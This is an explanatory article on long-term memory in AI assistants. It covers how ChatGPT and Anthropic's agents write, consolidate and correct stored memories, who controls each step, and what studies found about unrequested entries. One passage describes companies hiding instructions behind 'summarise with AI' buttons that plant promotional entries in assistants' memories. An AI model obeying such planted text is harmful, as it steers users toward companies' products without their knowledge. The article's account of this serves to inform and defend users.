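# Who Controls What an AI System Remembers, and Who Corrects It

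## What an AI assistant remembers and who can change it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs built around a language model, which produces text in reply to text. In early 2024, OpenAI added a memory feature that let ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations in new ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have since added their own versions. Kumari reports in *AI memory explained* that Apple, Google, OpenAI and Meta are also introducing features that draw on people's emails, messages, photos and calendars. An assistant with memory is a persistent system, meaning that its later behaviour depends on information from earlier sessions. Users supply most of that information, but they share control over it with several other parties.

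A hypothetical user tells her assistant in March that she is training for a marathon in October. In June she tears a knee ligament and stops running, but doesn't tell the assistant. When she asks for a week of dinners in August, it gives her a menu for someone who runs sixty kilometres a week. The Hindustan Times article describes much the same case. In an FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, OpenAI gave "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle" as examples of memories that could contradict each other in its older system. The runner's case is harder than OpenAI's because she never told the assistant about her injury.

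### Four things that people call memory

The model weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. They contain what the model learned about marathons and knees in general, but nothing about the runner. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) write that an assistant almost never learns from a user by changing the underlying model, and they call the belief that it does so with each user a misconception.

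The current conversation is the text the runner and the assistant have exchanged in this session. The application resends it to the model, in full or as a summary, with every new message. In August, it contains a request for dinners and no mention of running.

Stored memory is information that the application keeps outside the weights and supplies to the model in later sessions. The marathon is stored this way, perhaps as a saved memory, a separate item that reads "the user is training for a marathon". The mechanism can be simple. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison examined the first version of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and found a tool called "bio", to which the model could send a note. The note then appeared as text in the model's context at the start of later conversations, so the model reads about the marathon in the same way as it reads the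 question about dinner.

Retained logs are the transcripts and technical records on the provider's servers. Loomba and Leong count three kinds of memory and put everything the application retains in one category, but logs should be separate because a record can exist for years without affecting any answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Other people may also read logs. Which?'s *How to stop AI chatbots from using your data* quotes Google's statement that human reviewers look at a subset of Gemini chats. Logs and stored memory have become harder to distinguish, though, because newer systems build their memories from old chats.

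The torn ligament is in none of the four places, except as a general fact of anatomy in the weights.

### The memory cycle

A stored memory begins when the system writes it, that is, picks something out of a conversation as worth keeping. The system then stores it, in a list, a database or a page of prose. Consolidation comes next in many products: background processing that merges, summarises, updates or drops stored memories. Retrieval is the choice of which memories the model sees when it answers. A correction is any signal that something the system stored or did was wrong and should change, and deletion takes the item out of the store. Two lines are enough to write this down:

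answer = f(w, q, R(M, q))

M' = U(M, G(x), c)

The first line describes how the system produces an answer. In it, w stands for the weights, q for the request and the conversation so far, and M for everything in stored memory. The retrieval step, R, takes the memory and the request and returns the few items that seem relevant. The model, f, turns the weights, the request and those items into an answer.

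The second line describes how the memory changes. Here x is an interaction, such as a chat or a document the assistant read, G is the filter that determines what the system saves from it, and c is the correction, if anyone makes one. The update, U, combines the old memory, the newly saved material and the correction into the new memory, M'. Deletion is a correction that makes U drop an item. Consolidation is U running in the background, often without a correction.

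Researchers use more elaborate versions of the two lines above. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, use one operator to form candidate memories, a second to merge them into the store and settle conflicts, and a third to retrieve memories. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses a single transition from old memory to new, and includes a user's corrections in the experience that drives it. The two lines above give the correction its own letter because the person who corrects a memory may not be the person whose conversation produced it.

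In August the runner's M contains the marathon. When she asks about food, R returns the marathon as relevant, and the model f plans for a long-distance runner, which is reasonable given its input. The fault is in the second line, not in this step, because for two months x did not mention the knee and c was empty.

Suppose instead that she had mentioned the knee in passing while asking for help with an insurance form. Whether the injury was stored would then have depended on G. OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), its announcement of the feature, that it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. A filter meant to protect the runner's privacy could therefore have kept out her torn ligament, the one fact that would have corrected the assistant's memory of her, while letting the marathon through. Even if the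 injury had passed the filter, U might have left both items in the store, and R might have returned only the marathon.

### Who can reach which step

Control over memory therefore takes several forms. Whoever sets G determines what information about the runner is available later. Whoever sets R can change every answer without altering her stored memory, by changing which items reach the model. Whoever sets U determines what her words become after she says them, and whoever controls c can object.

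In practice, a user can have one of these powers without another. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting the original source. A user who presses it has reached R but may believe that she has reached M.

| Party | What it can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | w, G, R, U and the logs | OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory system in June 2026 |
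| Deploying organisation, such as an employer or a hospital | Whether memory runs for its members, and for which of them | Administrators of ChatGPT's healthcare workspaces choose whether to make the newest memory system available |
| User | x, through what she says; c; deletion; the off switch | The runner types "I no longer run" into her memory summary |
| The system itself | Single choices under G, R and U | The model treats the marathon as relevant to dinner |
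| Outside authors of text | x | A web page or e-mail that the assistant reads contains a claim about the user |
| Courts and regulators | Logs, rights to c and deletion, the launch of the feature | European law gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected |

The system has a separate row because developers increasingly leave individual choices to the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes fixed rules, such as "keep the most recent items", from arrangements in which the language model decides case by case whether to write, retrieve or revise. Under the second arrangement, the developer still sets the terms, but no person has approved the specific choice that put the marathon into the dinner plan. The paper also describes an outer loop in which feedback changes both the memories and the rules for managing them. Whoever supplies that feedback affects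 G, R and U for all later conversations, and so has more power than someone who corrects one item.

Outside authors can affect only x, and they do so without the user's knowledge. Loomba and Leong point out that once stored information can influence later behaviour, an attacker has a reason to manipulate what the system stores, for instance by hiding an instruction in a document or web page. Text written without malice can also affect what the assistant remembers. If it can read the runner's mail, a race organiser's newsletter might be enough to keep the marathon in its memory.

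Courts and regulators influence what an assistant remembers less directly. Loomba and Leong cite the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to rectification, and the CCPA, California's privacy law, which gives a right to correct. The CCPA also counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so it can cover what the system concluded about the runner as well as what she typed. Regulators can also affect whether a feature appears at all. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it left out the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area and Switzerland pending further regulatory review, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*. Legal demands can also prevent logs from being deleted after a user has switched history off, as Observer's *What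 Happens When Your A.I. Chat Lives on the Blockchain?* (2026) points out. The article promotes a rival design in which users hold their own data, but the point doesn't depend on that design.

### How ChatGPT's memory changed from 2024 to 2026

These powers can shift within a single product, as they have in ChatGPT. OpenAI began a small test of saved memories in February 2024 and launched the feature that April. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, compared this first version to a notebook for jotting things down. The system saved memories only during a conversation. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the later redesign, says the system relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July".

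Users and the model both decided what went into ChatGPT's saved memory from the start. OpenAI told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, however, describes the decision as the users' alone. In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice that appears when a memory changes, which at least gave users a chance to object.

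In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", reads the chat history and curates memories from it without the user asking. The material for a memory thus grew from one remark to years of conversation, and the system now writes memories while the user is away. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025, with only short-term continuity between conversations.

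OpenAI introduced the rebuilt system on 4 June 2026 in a post that Thurrott reproduced. It replaces the list of separate facts with a prose profile, sorted under headings such as work and travel. The system keeps the profile updated, and users can read and correct a summary of it. They can still go back to the older list where OpenAI offers the option. In OpenAI's own tests, reported by The Decoder, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent for the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The success rate on questions where the passage of time matters rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

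Those are large gains, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and the system still failed about a quarter of the time-sensitive questions. The tests also measure a different problem from the runner's. In OpenAI's example of a fresh memory, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The system can make that change using only the date, but it can't detect a torn ligament that way. The same kind of revision could turn "training for a marathon in October" into "ran a marathon in October", which would be worse than the stale version because it looks up to date.

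### Why correcting a memory differs from correcting the weights

Stored memories are one kind of developmental input, meaning anything that lastingly changes a system's behaviour. The others are the text it trained on, people's feedback on its answers, written principles from the developer, and corrections. Some of these inputs act through w and others through M. In the two lines above, w helps to produce every answer, but the update U does not change it. Changing w requires separate training, which the developer runs.

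If the runner types "I tore a ligament and no longer run", the system can change a single record that affects only her, and she can change it back next week. If the model gives everyone poor advice about recovering from knee injuries, a note in the runner's memory might improve her answers but not anyone else's. To fix the advice for everyone, the developer has to train the model on better examples, and the new weights then apply to every user, including those whose answers were already fine.

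The technical literature mostly agrees that memory is easier to correct in an external store than in a model's weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that a system can revise individual records in an external store, or keep old versions of them, without altering the model. Once training has spread an experience across the weights, developers struggle to locate it, trace its origin or remove it alone, and even a successful edit to one fact can damage unrelated abilities. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory research, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly rate memory outside the weights as strongest on permissions, deletion logs and provenance (a record of where an item came from and who changed it), and memory inside the model as weakest on audit and deletion. These judgements cover whole families of designs, and a particular product may keep poor records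 of its external store even though the design allows excellent ones.

Removing a memory can still be difficult. Deleting the chat in which the runner mentioned the marathon does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. If she switches memory off and later switches it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats. To remove the marathon, she has to find every place that mentions it.

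Information can also move from M to w. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The runner can turn the setting off and delete the marathon from the assistant's memory. But if OpenAI has already trained a model on the chat, whatever the chat contributed is part of the weights and isn't stored as a separate item she can delete.

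## Who decides what is saved

An entry can get into an assistant's stored memory in three ways. The user can ask for it, as the runner would by typing "remember that I'm training for a marathon". The system can save a remark from the conversation without being asked. Text from a third party, such as a web page the assistant is summarising, can also cause the assistant to store something. Two studies of ChatGPT users' records, covering about 9,100 saved entries in total, found that users had asked for under 5 per cent of them.

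### How ChatGPT wrote an entry

ChatGPT's older saved-memory system left a trace of each entry in the archive that users can download. Suppose the runner asks for a stretching routine and mentions in passing that she is training for a marathon. Besides answering her, the model can send a message to the "bio" tool, which Willison found in 2024. That message is the memory, and the model chooses its wording, perhaps "User is training for a marathon in October". The tool saves the text to her account and returns the confirmation "model set context updated". The app may show her a notice.

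Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, followed these steps in reverse. They searched people's archives for the tool's confirmation, traced it to the message in which the model had called the tool, and then found the user's message just before that. This gave them the stored text of every entry and the message that prompted it. In one example from the app, the user wrote "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved it, although the message contained no request to remember anything.

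### What 2,050 entries contained

The archives came from 80 people whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days of active use. They obtained copies of their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated them. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

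Only 84 of the entries, about 4 per cent, followed an explicit request. Twenty-five people had made at least one, so most people with saved memories had never asked for any.

| Finding | How Dash and colleagues measured it | Agreement with human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of entries explicitly requested | Search for words such as "remember" or "save" in the user's preceding message | None reported |
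| 28% contain personal data, 7% data in legally sensitive categories | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the GDPR's definitions | 74% on average, on 100 entries |
| 52% contain psychological information | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state | 93% on average |
| 84% grounded in what the user said | Overlap between the entry's words and the user's history | Not applicable; GPT-4o also rated support for each entry, with 93.7% agreement on a sample of 50 |

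About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) fell into legally sensitive categories, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. OpenAI's filter was meant to keep these out unless the user asked. Users had requested only 84 entries, so even if all of those were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries were saved without a request. Health was the most common subject, and 35 per cent of participants had something about their health in memory.

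But these figures depend on GPT-4o's labels, and the model disagreed with the human annotators about a quarter of the time. Errors at a similar rate could account for much of a category that makes up only 7 per cent of the data. The finding that 54 per cent of participants had at least one sensitive entry is even less reliable, because one wrong label is enough to add a person to the count. The 28 per cent figure for personal data also depends on how GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That could include almost everything stored under a named account, so the model must have applied the definition narrowly.

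Much of this "psychological information" is also less intimate than the term suggests. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences, so a note that someone likes short answers would probably count. But some entries were very personal, such as one that recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions and another that recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

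The 84 per cent for grounding is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes memories ChatGPT saved in earlier conversations. Text the system wrote itself can therefore count as support for a new memory. If ChatGPT had already saved the runner's marathon, a later note about her "marathon diet" would score well even if she had only asked for a pasta recipe. When Dash and colleagues compared entries with only the message that triggered them, the overlap fell to 47 per cent.

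GPT-4o's separate ratings are more informative. It rated 77 per cent of the entries as stated by users directly or in other words, 14 per cent as following logically, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess. Some of the low ratings were too low because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Other ratings may be too high, because GPT-4o was also the model the participants had been talking to and may accept the kinds of inference it tends to make.

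Even a perfect grounding score would not show whether a memory is still true. For example, the runner's injury doesn't change how well grounded her marathon entry is.

### A second sample, and what keywords miss

The 4 per cent figure comes from a keyword search, which can miss requests to remember and count sentences that aren't requests. It would miss "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", which contains none of the terms that Dash and colleagues list, and it would count "Which store sells running shoes?" because of the word "store". The listed terms are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 people with memories mostly wrote in other languages.

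Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a better search on a larger sample. They searched for a list of phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near-matches to allow for typing errors and varied spellings. They read 200 messages by hand to set the threshold for a near-match. Of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users, they attributed 4.64 per cent (about 327) to a direct request.

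The two studies don't share data. Zaman and Hoque's participants lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and were recruited through a different site, Clickworker. Their donations date from February 2026. Such similar shares among such different people are good evidence that the result isn't specific to one sample.

The studies' methods are much less independent than their samples. Zaman and Hoque adopted the earlier study's approach, including its reliance on the one message before each update. If a user had said in January "keep notes on my training as we go", both searches would have attributed every later training note to the system. The size of this error is unknown, but it would have to be very large to reverse the finding. Even if the keyword searches missed four out of every five real requests, users would have started only 20 to 25 per cent of the entries.

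Both studies also begin with entries that exist. They can't show how often a user asked ChatGPT to remember something and it failed to.

Zaman and Hoque mainly studied health, where their figures need more careful reading. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to give each memory a category and a risk score, and they report health disclosures in 41 per cent of memories. But the model also gave 82 per cent of memories the lowest score, which means they contain no personal health data or only general information. At least 1,600 entries must therefore have both a health label and the lowest score. Most of the entries with a health label recorded someone's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers count because such details can help to identify a patient. The 18 per cent of memories that scored above the minimum is a safer estimate of health disclosures.

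They also argue that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information, but their totals don't show this. High or extreme scores went to 3.62 per cent of conversations and 3.63 per cent of memories. Even so, OpenAI's filter should have made such material rarer in memory. The filter may have removed some of it, since memories are about the user more often than conversations are, but 135 entries still dealt with stigmatised matters such as mental illness, sexual health or drug use.

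Both studies describe the older list of saved memories. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the downloadable archive stopped including individual entries after the redesign, so outside researchers can't repeat either study in the same way on the new system.

An experiment by Dash and colleagues hints at the effect of wider collection. They used open models to imitate ChatGPT's choice of memories, with examples from five users, and then had them draw a memory from every message, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories with sensitive personal content rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent, and the share with psychological content rose from 52 per cent to between 55 and 59 per cent. These increases are modest, but the total number of memories was far larger. The imitations were rough, and OpenAI's background process may choose quite differently.

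### Saving without asking

There is a good case for letting the system choose. Most people don't curate their memories. If ChatGPT had saved only what users explicitly requested, the 65 people in the first study would have had 84 entries between them, just over one each. Users also can't always tell what will matter later. When the runner mentioned her knee while filling in an insurance form, she had no reason to ask the system to remember it for a later question about dinner.

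The system could ask before it saves. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, Dash and colleagues counted about eleven user messages for every memory. Questions that frequent would tire most people, who would probably start to click "yes" without reading. Yet the burden looks lighter over a longer period. The 65 people averaged 32 entries each, and Zaman and Hoque's whole sample, which includes people with no memories, sent about 150 messages for every update. A user might well put up with a question every 150 messages.

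Zaman and Hoque answer the argument from convenience by arguing that people share information for a particular purpose. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was disclosed. A person who describes a symptom to get advice may expect it to be used only in that chat. On this view, keeping a record can violate privacy even if the record is accurate, and an exact note that someone is receiving treatment for opioid addiction may harm her more than a garbled one.

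Defenders of automatic saving can answer that users did agree to it, since OpenAI had told them about it and they could turn memory off. The two sides disagree about whether one general setting can replace consent to each entry. The setting is a better substitute if users learn what the system has saved while they can still object. In their own trials, Zaman and Hoque found that the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear, though they couldn't tell from the donated archives how often it was missing.

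A system could ask before saving only some kinds of information, rather than always or never asking. If ChatGPT had asked only about the legally sensitive categories, the people in the first study would have faced about two questions each, which seems a small burden. But a system has to recognise sensitive information before it can ask about it, and GPT-4o's labels suggest that it would make many mistakes.

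Dash and colleagues tried another kind of user control, a tool that rewords a message before the assistant reads it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which reveals less about the person asking. On about 36 test messages, GPT-4o judged nearly all the new versions more private, and the answers stayed similar. But the tool protects users by withholding personal details from the assistant, so it doesn't help someone who wants the assistant to remember those details and use them well.

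### Training a system to choose

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, argue that fixed rules for memory handle delay badly, because the value of a memory may not appear until many conversations later. They treat each choice about memory as one step in a long series and set the system the goal of maximising

E[ Σ γᵗ C(Sₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ₊₁) ]

Here t numbers the decisions. Sₜ is the information available to the system, namely the current message and the memory it can reach. Aₜ is its choice to read, add or delete. Wₜ₊₁ is whatever happens next outside its control, such as a new question from the user. C measures how much the choice contributed, and γ, a number below 1, gives later contributions less weight. E is an average over possible futures, since the actual one can't be known in advance.

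In June, saving a record of the runner's torn ligament doesn't help with her insurance form. The record becomes useful in August, when she asks about dinner. If γ is very small, the system gives August little weight and doesn't keep the record. Sun and colleagues would also attach an estimate of uncertainty to each proposed addition or deletion, so that the system could avoid deleting an item whose future usefulness is very uncertain.

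The paper offers a framework, with no new algorithm or experiment, and leaves C for the designer to define. Its suggested terms include accuracy, user satisfaction, retrieval quality, and penalties for letting the store grow. A designer could add a term for whether the user wanted the item saved, but the paper's examples don't include one.

In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built and tested AgeMem, a system that lets a language model add, update or delete entries in its long-term memory. The model can also retrieve entries and summarise or filter the current conversation. It learns when to use each operation by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher score.

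Each training exercise has three stages. The model first sees information in a casual conversation and may save parts of it. The trainers then clear the conversation, leave the saved memories in place, and add irrelevant messages. Finally, they ask a question that depends on the earlier information. The model attempts each exercise several times, and the training compares the total scores. Every step in an attempt receives the same credit or blame, so a good final answer also reinforces the earlier decision to save the fact it relied on.

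The score is a weighted sum of rewards for the answer, for handling the conversation economically and for managing long-term memory, less penalties for running over the limits. By default, the memory reward is the average of three parts:

- storage = high-quality entries ÷ all entries added
- maintenance = 1 if the model updated or deleted anything, otherwise 0
- relevance = a language model's rating of how well the retrieved memories fit the question

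The "high-quality" label defines what is worth keeping. A language model assigns it to an entry after looking at the final question and its expected answer, so an entry counts as good if it helps answer a question the trainers have already chosen. A fact that matters to the user but helps with none of those questions gets no credit and lowers the average score.

The second line is cruder. Yu and colleagues describe it as a reward for meaningful updates and deletions, but their formula doesn't test whether a change is meaningful. A model that deleted the runner's injury from memory would get the same reward as one that deleted her marathon. The reward for the final answer would correct this only when the question depended on the missing fact.

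Training changed how the model used its memory. A version built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.92 additions per exercise to 1.64, and began to make occasional updates and deletions, which it had almost never done before. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the quality score of its memories was 0.479, compared with 0.533 under the full reward. The same model with the same tools kept different things depending on how its designers scored it.

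AgeMem also beat the other memory systems in the comparison, averaging 42.0 against 37.1 for the best of them on the same model. But the tests were text-based tasks such as household chores, planning puzzles and questions about published facts. None involved real users, and Yu and colleagues name such a trial as an important next step. Their results are good evidence that a designer can shape what a system saves, but they don't show whether people would approve of the selection.

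A reward for completing tasks may not even produce a faithful record. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past, character and preferences. An assistant helped each user with ordinary tasks in which these facts could come up, and the researchers tried to reconstruct the facts from what the assistant had stored. An assistant with no memory completed 99.9 per cent of the tasks, the same as most of the assistants with memory. Yet the three systems whose full stores the researchers could properly read scored only 0.61 to 0.62 out of 1 for recovery, and they scored lower when the researchers used each system's normal search.

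Preferences survived best and single past events worst. Systems often kept the event but lost what it had led to. For example, a system might record that someone tore a ligament but not that the injury ended their running.

The users here were simulated and language models did the grading, so the exact scores should be read with caution. The near-perfect task results are also partly due to the design, because the tasks rarely required information from earlier sessions, unlike AgeMem's final questions. But a lot of everyday help rarely requires it either, and a developer who rewarded an assistant for that kind of help would do almost nothing to make its memory accurate.

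Ma and colleagues suggest training systems to improve recovery directly. That would make the record more complete, but it would also reward a system for keeping everything it could about the user, including the disclosures that Zaman and Hoque want it not to save. Whoever writes the reward has to choose between a complete record and leaving those disclosures out, and so far the developer has made that choice.

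### Entries that outsiders plant

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. A user who clicks the button expects a summary, but the assistant may also store a note that the company is a trusted source or should be recommended first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to Qazinform's *Your AI may be poisoned and you would never know*, the sample came from AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days, and some of the prompts promoted health and financial websites.

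The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the companies as ordinary businesses with professional websites, including a security provider. It also reports Microsoft's caveat that the prompts' success varied between assistants and changed as providers improved their defences. The figures therefore count attempts, and don't show how many users' saved memories changed or how common the practice is outside the e-mail links that Microsoft examined.

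Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) explains that a planted entry can affect answers in later conversations on unrelated subjects. In June, the runner might press such a button on a supplement company's article about joint pain, then find the company's products in a dinner plan the assistant writes for her in August.

Help Net Security advises users to look through their stored memories and delete any they didn't create intentionally. That is difficult when users asked for only about one entry in twenty, because most entries will be unfamiliar. Planted entries might not be identifiable in the archives either. The instructions that create them often contain the word "remember" and can reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, so a keyword search like the ones in the two ChatGPT studies would count the resulting entry as the user's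 own request.

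## How saved memories are merged and rewritten

Consolidation can change the wording of any memory entry after it is saved, usually without the user's involvement.

A language model reads the existing memory and a set of past conversations, and looks for entries about the same thing. Suppose the runner's memory contains "training for a marathon in October", "runs five times a week" and "looking for a plumber", and she has since mentioned that she now runs before work. The model might merge the two running entries, add the new detail and drop the one about the plumber, leaving "trains before work five times a week for an October marathon". The new line is tidier, but it doesn't show how old each detail is, so a reader couldn't tell if "five times a week" dated from January and the rest from May.

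Repairing a bad rewrite depends on what the system keeps. Someone can check what the user said if the system saved the conversations, and can restore the earlier version of the memory if the system saved that too.

### ChatGPT's profile

OpenAI says the system it introduced in June 2026 is meant to carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. The company also shows what can happen if the system doesn't update its memory of the Singapore trip described earlier. A user back home in California asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore at 5.19 in the morning because it still has an old note that the user is there.

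The second aim covers instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), stated preferences ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit ones, such as a person near San Francisco wanting local suggestions. Implicit preferences are guesses, and even a stated preference can change in strength. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user prefers hotels with strong air conditioning. The sample answer describes air conditioning as a "hard gate" and the user's requirement as "unusually strict". OpenAI doesn't show the earlier chats, so a reader can't tell whether the user put it that strongly or the system added the emphasis.

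OpenAI's own tests also found that the new system was better at following preferences. The Decoder reports success rates of 31.4 per cent for the 2024 system and 71.3 per cent for the new one. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives a rate of 55.3 per cent for 2025.

The comparison with 2024 is weak evidence about rewriting itself, because the 2024 system had only its short list of saved facts, while the later ones could draw on past chats. The rise between 2025 and 2026 is better evidence, since both systems had the chat history. But the tests score ChatGPT's answers to questions where memory matters. They don't measure how many false statements the profile contains, and a false statement that no test question touches doesn't lower the score.

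ChatGPT's original chats remain after consolidation unless the user deletes them, but the wording of the memory is less stable. OpenAI says that information derived from chat history, unlike an explicit saved memory, can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. Its help page lists version history among the possible controls for the older saved memories but mentions none for the new summary, which is the user's main means of correcting the profile. A user who notices a mistake may therefore be able to find the chat it came from but not the rewrite that introduced it.

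### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic has a similar process for developers, which it calls "dreaming." It announced dreaming on 6 May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Developers use this service to run agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The article contrasts dreaming, which works across many sessions and agents, with compaction, in which a model condenses one long conversation so that it can continue.

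Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation describes a process, called a dream, for cleaning up an agent's memory store. Agents write notes to the store as they work, and over time it fills with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A dream takes one store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The system copies the store, and a Claude model chosen by the developer reads the transcripts and reorganises the copy, leaving the original unchanged. The model merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds what Anthropic calls new insights. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.

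The developer can steer the process with instructions such as "focus on coding-style preferences". These affect what the model reads closely, merges and drops, so whoever writes them helps decide what every agent on the project will know. They work only at that general level. An instruction to change one particular sentence usually does nothing, so the developer has to edit the finished store instead.

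Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process. The developer chooses whether it updates memory automatically or waits for someone to review the changes. Review is safer but hard to do well. A person who reads only the new memory store can judge whether an entry is plausible, but may need to read as many as 100 transcripts to learn whether it is true. The developer can narrow the search by following a log of what the dream reads and writes. A company that runs dreams every night will be tempted to skip these checks, particularly if the first few dreams look fine.

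The rule of keeping the latest value can also go wrong. Recency is a decent guide to someone's current address, but not to which of two sources is more reliable. If a client tells one agent on Monday to use American spelling, and another agent guesses on Tuesday from an old contract that the client is British, the later note is the worse one.

Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. The result comes from a customer, and the product announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate. A completion rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the starting rate must have been about 17 per cent or lower, which suggests that the agents were failing at something basic. That fits Anthropic's description of the agents remembering workarounds for file types and quirks of particular tools. Shared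 memory should work best for notes like these, because the next agent to try a workaround finds out at once whether it works, while notes about people can rarely be tested so quickly.

### How a rewrite goes wrong

Suppose the runner does tell her assistant about the injury in June. The following sequence is invented, but summarising easily produces each kind of change in it.

| Stage | Text | Change |
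|---|---|---|
| Her message | "I've torn a knee ligament. My physio thinks I may be off running until autumn." | None yet |
| First rewrite | "User has a torn knee ligament and can't run until autumn" | The physio's guess becomes a fact |
| Second rewrite | "User can't run because of a knee injury" | The end date disappears, and a temporary state becomes permanent |
| Third rewrite | "User has limited mobility and needs step-free places" | The entry absorbs a chat in which she looked for a step-free hotel for her father |

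By November her knee has healed, and she asks for ideas for a weekend in the hills. The assistant suggests a scenic railway and a museum with a lift. She never told it that she had trouble walking, so she may not know what to correct.

Someone who saw only the previous version could defend each of these rewrites. The damage comes from using each rewrite as the source for the next. A process that went back to the June message could recover both the "may" and the "until autumn". Anthropic's dreams read the old store together with selected transcripts, so they can check the June message only if its transcript was selected. OpenAI says its process refers to chat history but doesn't say how much each new profile depends on the last one.

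The same kind of mistake spreads further when agents share memory. Suppose one of a law firm's agents fails to upload a document because a court's website is down, but notes in the shared store that the site rejects that type of file. A dream turns the note into general advice. Every agent then converts its files first, and every upload succeeds, so nothing in the transcripts contradicts the advice. The next dream finds dozens of sessions in which agents converted the file and succeeded. Anthropic lists "workflows that agents converge on" among the patterns that dreaming can find, but these agents converged because they had all read the same note, so their agreement adds no evidence that the note is right.

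### Experiments on accumulated error

Agents rely heavily on what they have stored. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents: one that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent could look up past tasks similar to the current one and use the stored solutions as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the system also saves the new attempt, the agent then has two bad examples to copy.

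The researchers started each agent with the same small memory and varied what it could add:

| What the agent added to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

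The figures are success rates. An agent that saved everything did worse than one that learned nothing, and clearly worse on two of the tasks. Using a language model as the filter helped a great deal with medical records but left the driving agent below its starting point. Only the filter with access to the correct answers improved all three agents by more than a fraction of a point. Xiong and colleagues present that filter as a stand-in for strict human review, which overstates how accurate human reviewers are. A personal assistant also couldn't use such a filter, because only the runner knows the state of the runner's knee.

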